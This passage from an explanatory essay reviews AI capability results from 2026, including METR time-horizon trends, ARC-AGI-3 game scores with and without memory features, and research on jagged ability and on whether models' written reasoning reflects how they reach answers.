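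If a model failed only through independent errors, as in the simple calculation for the Tower of Hanoi, doubling its horizon would require halving its per-step error rate. But in software work, an agent can run its program, see that a test fails and fix the mistake, so its horizon can grow because it makes fewer errors or because it catches more of them.

Two statistical checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes,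 longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Length was an equally poor guide to difficulty across the four Apple puzzles.

Even with these reservations, it is hard to argue as of December 2026 that errors must accumulate and limit language models to short tasks. The evidence comes mostly from software, where a model gets plenty of feedback as it works.

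### Hierarchical planning

Hierarchical planning means dividing a distant goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones, as the recursive Hanoi solution does. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Hassabis listing hierarchical planning, reasoning and long-term memory among the abilities that models lacked. In a separate interview with CMSWire, he says that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, and mentions continual learning, better memory and better long-term planning.

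No result from 2026 isolates this ability, but some show models dividing up a problem that nobody had divided for them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, which could run code, played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. The model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then a second for combat and a third to predict the patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game.

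AlphaNPI's designers supplied its subprograms, whereas Astra chose the parts itself. But a maze, a fight and a patrol route are fairly natural parts, and programmers have written many programs for each. Astra's work is good evidence that a model can organise a plan from familiar parts. It is less clear whether a model could divide a problem in an unfamiliar way, as a difficult Andrews–Curtis presentation might require.

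### Games without instructions

The maze belongs to ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test learning in unfamiliar settings. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. The games therefore lack the condition that, according to Hassabis, made board games easy.

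The score measures efficiency as well as success. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games for the first time. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
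|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | Not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The March and July scores are from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the December scores are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). All are for games that the foundation keeps private.

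In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported on an analysis of why two leading models still scored below 1 per cent. Results four months later showed that those errors were not a fundamental limit. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to learn Go, whereas Astra could work out a small new game with less practice than a person needs, though it had already learned a great deal from its training data.

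The two columns of scores differ mainly in what the model can keep between moves. In the standard set-up, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. With OpenAI's memory features, it also kept its hidden reasoning, and the software compressed the record when it grew too long. ARC Prize found that Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent with these features at every level of reasoning effort. Its score in the standard set-up ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features. With them, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first.

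The million-step Hanoi run worked without such a memory because each prompt contained everything needed for the next move. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the current screen doesn't show the rules, so the player has to learn them from earlier moves.

Other teams had models write the rules down. Zeng and colleagues' system has a model express its theory of the game as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and then plan with it. It scored about 99 per cent on the public games, but these may be easier than the hidden ones, and the team replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open model that recorded confirmed and rejected rules in files, and scored 75.56 per cent on a public leaderboard. The hard part is getting the program right from a few experiments. Once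 a model has a correct program, it has the well-specified transition model that Hassabis described and can plan by ordinary search.

These results cover only part of the problem of unfamiliar settings. ARC Prize says that the games are deterministic, with closed-ended goals, and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Frieder's system keeps everything it learns about a game in the model's current text and files, and the model's weights are not trained on the test games. That is enough to master a small game in one session, but it isn't the continual learning that Hassabis asked for, in which a system would build up skill over months of varied experience.

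### Goals without a checkable answer

Go, the Tower of Hanoi, the proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 games all end in a result that a simple program can verify. Reinforcement learning depends on such results, which helps explain why it has improved AI's coding and mathematics so much. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a research direction.

METR's November update included two tasks of this sort. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged whether the designs were useful. According to Newsroom America, they found that none were. The standard may have been high, since most of a researcher's own first ideas probably wouldn't meet it either. In the other task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, these results are the most direct evidence from 2026 that one of the five barriers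 remains.

The next test in the ARC series, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, is meant to measure whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. The mathematical results suggest that novelty alone isn't the obstacle, because nobody had found those proofs before. A model can produce many ideas for a proof and discard the ones that fail. When there is no dependable test for failure, the model has to judge the ideas well itself.

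### Jagged ability

GPT-5.6 Sol could settle an open conjecture but scored under 8 per cent on puzzle games that ordinary people can solve. Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged". It makes it harder to infer one ability from another, which works fairly well for people because their abilities tend to go together. For example, a person who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly learn a simple puzzle, and we would think a proof unlikely from someone who can't follow a short recipe.

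Judging an AI system's general capability from a few results can lead to overestimating or underestimating it. KataGo beat professionals but lost to an opponent that plays like a beginner. Bhatia's small model solved almost every scrambled 15-puzzle but failed on boards one move from the end. Someone who saw only these successes would have overestimated both systems, while someone who saw only the Hanoi failures of 2025 would have underestimated what language models were about to do in mathematics.

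Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has studied why a high score can mislead. In her research, reasoning models could do very well on a set of visual analogy puzzles by using superficial shortcuts instead of the general idea behind each puzzle. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" and recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out correct answers with a hoof. Investigators found that the horse was responding to small, unintended movements by the people who asked the questions. It usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

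The equivalent test for a language model is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. Renaming the people in River Crossing was an informal version of this test. Raju and Netrapalli also used it when they shuffled the disc labels in the Tower of Hanoi. Such controls work for failures as well. Changing the settings on ARC-AGI-3 left the games and the model's weights the same, so the earlier low score was partly due to the set-up.

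Both Apple's researchers and their critics used the models' written reasoning to explain the Hanoi failures. Mitchell warns that this text may not reflect the process inside the model, and that some of it isn't useful. Experiments described by Quanta Magazine support her warning. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal task did not fall. Researchers at Northeastern and Berkeley found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the reasoning steps in some open models had almost no effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

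Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models mostly perform "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning, in which the written steps help the model recall and combine pieces of its training data. In his view, Apple's study showed how many steps such a model can follow before it fails, and newer models can follow more without necessarily having learned the algorithm. This would explain much of the jaggedness in what models can do. But the theory is hard to test, because a new proof also consists largely of known steps in a new arrangement. Almost any success is compatible with the theory unless it specifies which arrangements models cannot produce.

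Bubeck thinks it is more productive to study what the models can do than to dwell on how they do it. Mitchell thinks how much the method matters depends on the use. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which scientists find useful although nobody knows exactly how it makes its predictions. A researcher can test a predicted structure, and a short program can check a list of Hanoi moves. When such checks aren't available, Mitchell wants models to reach the right answer for the right reason, because users will have little other basis for deciding whether to trust it.
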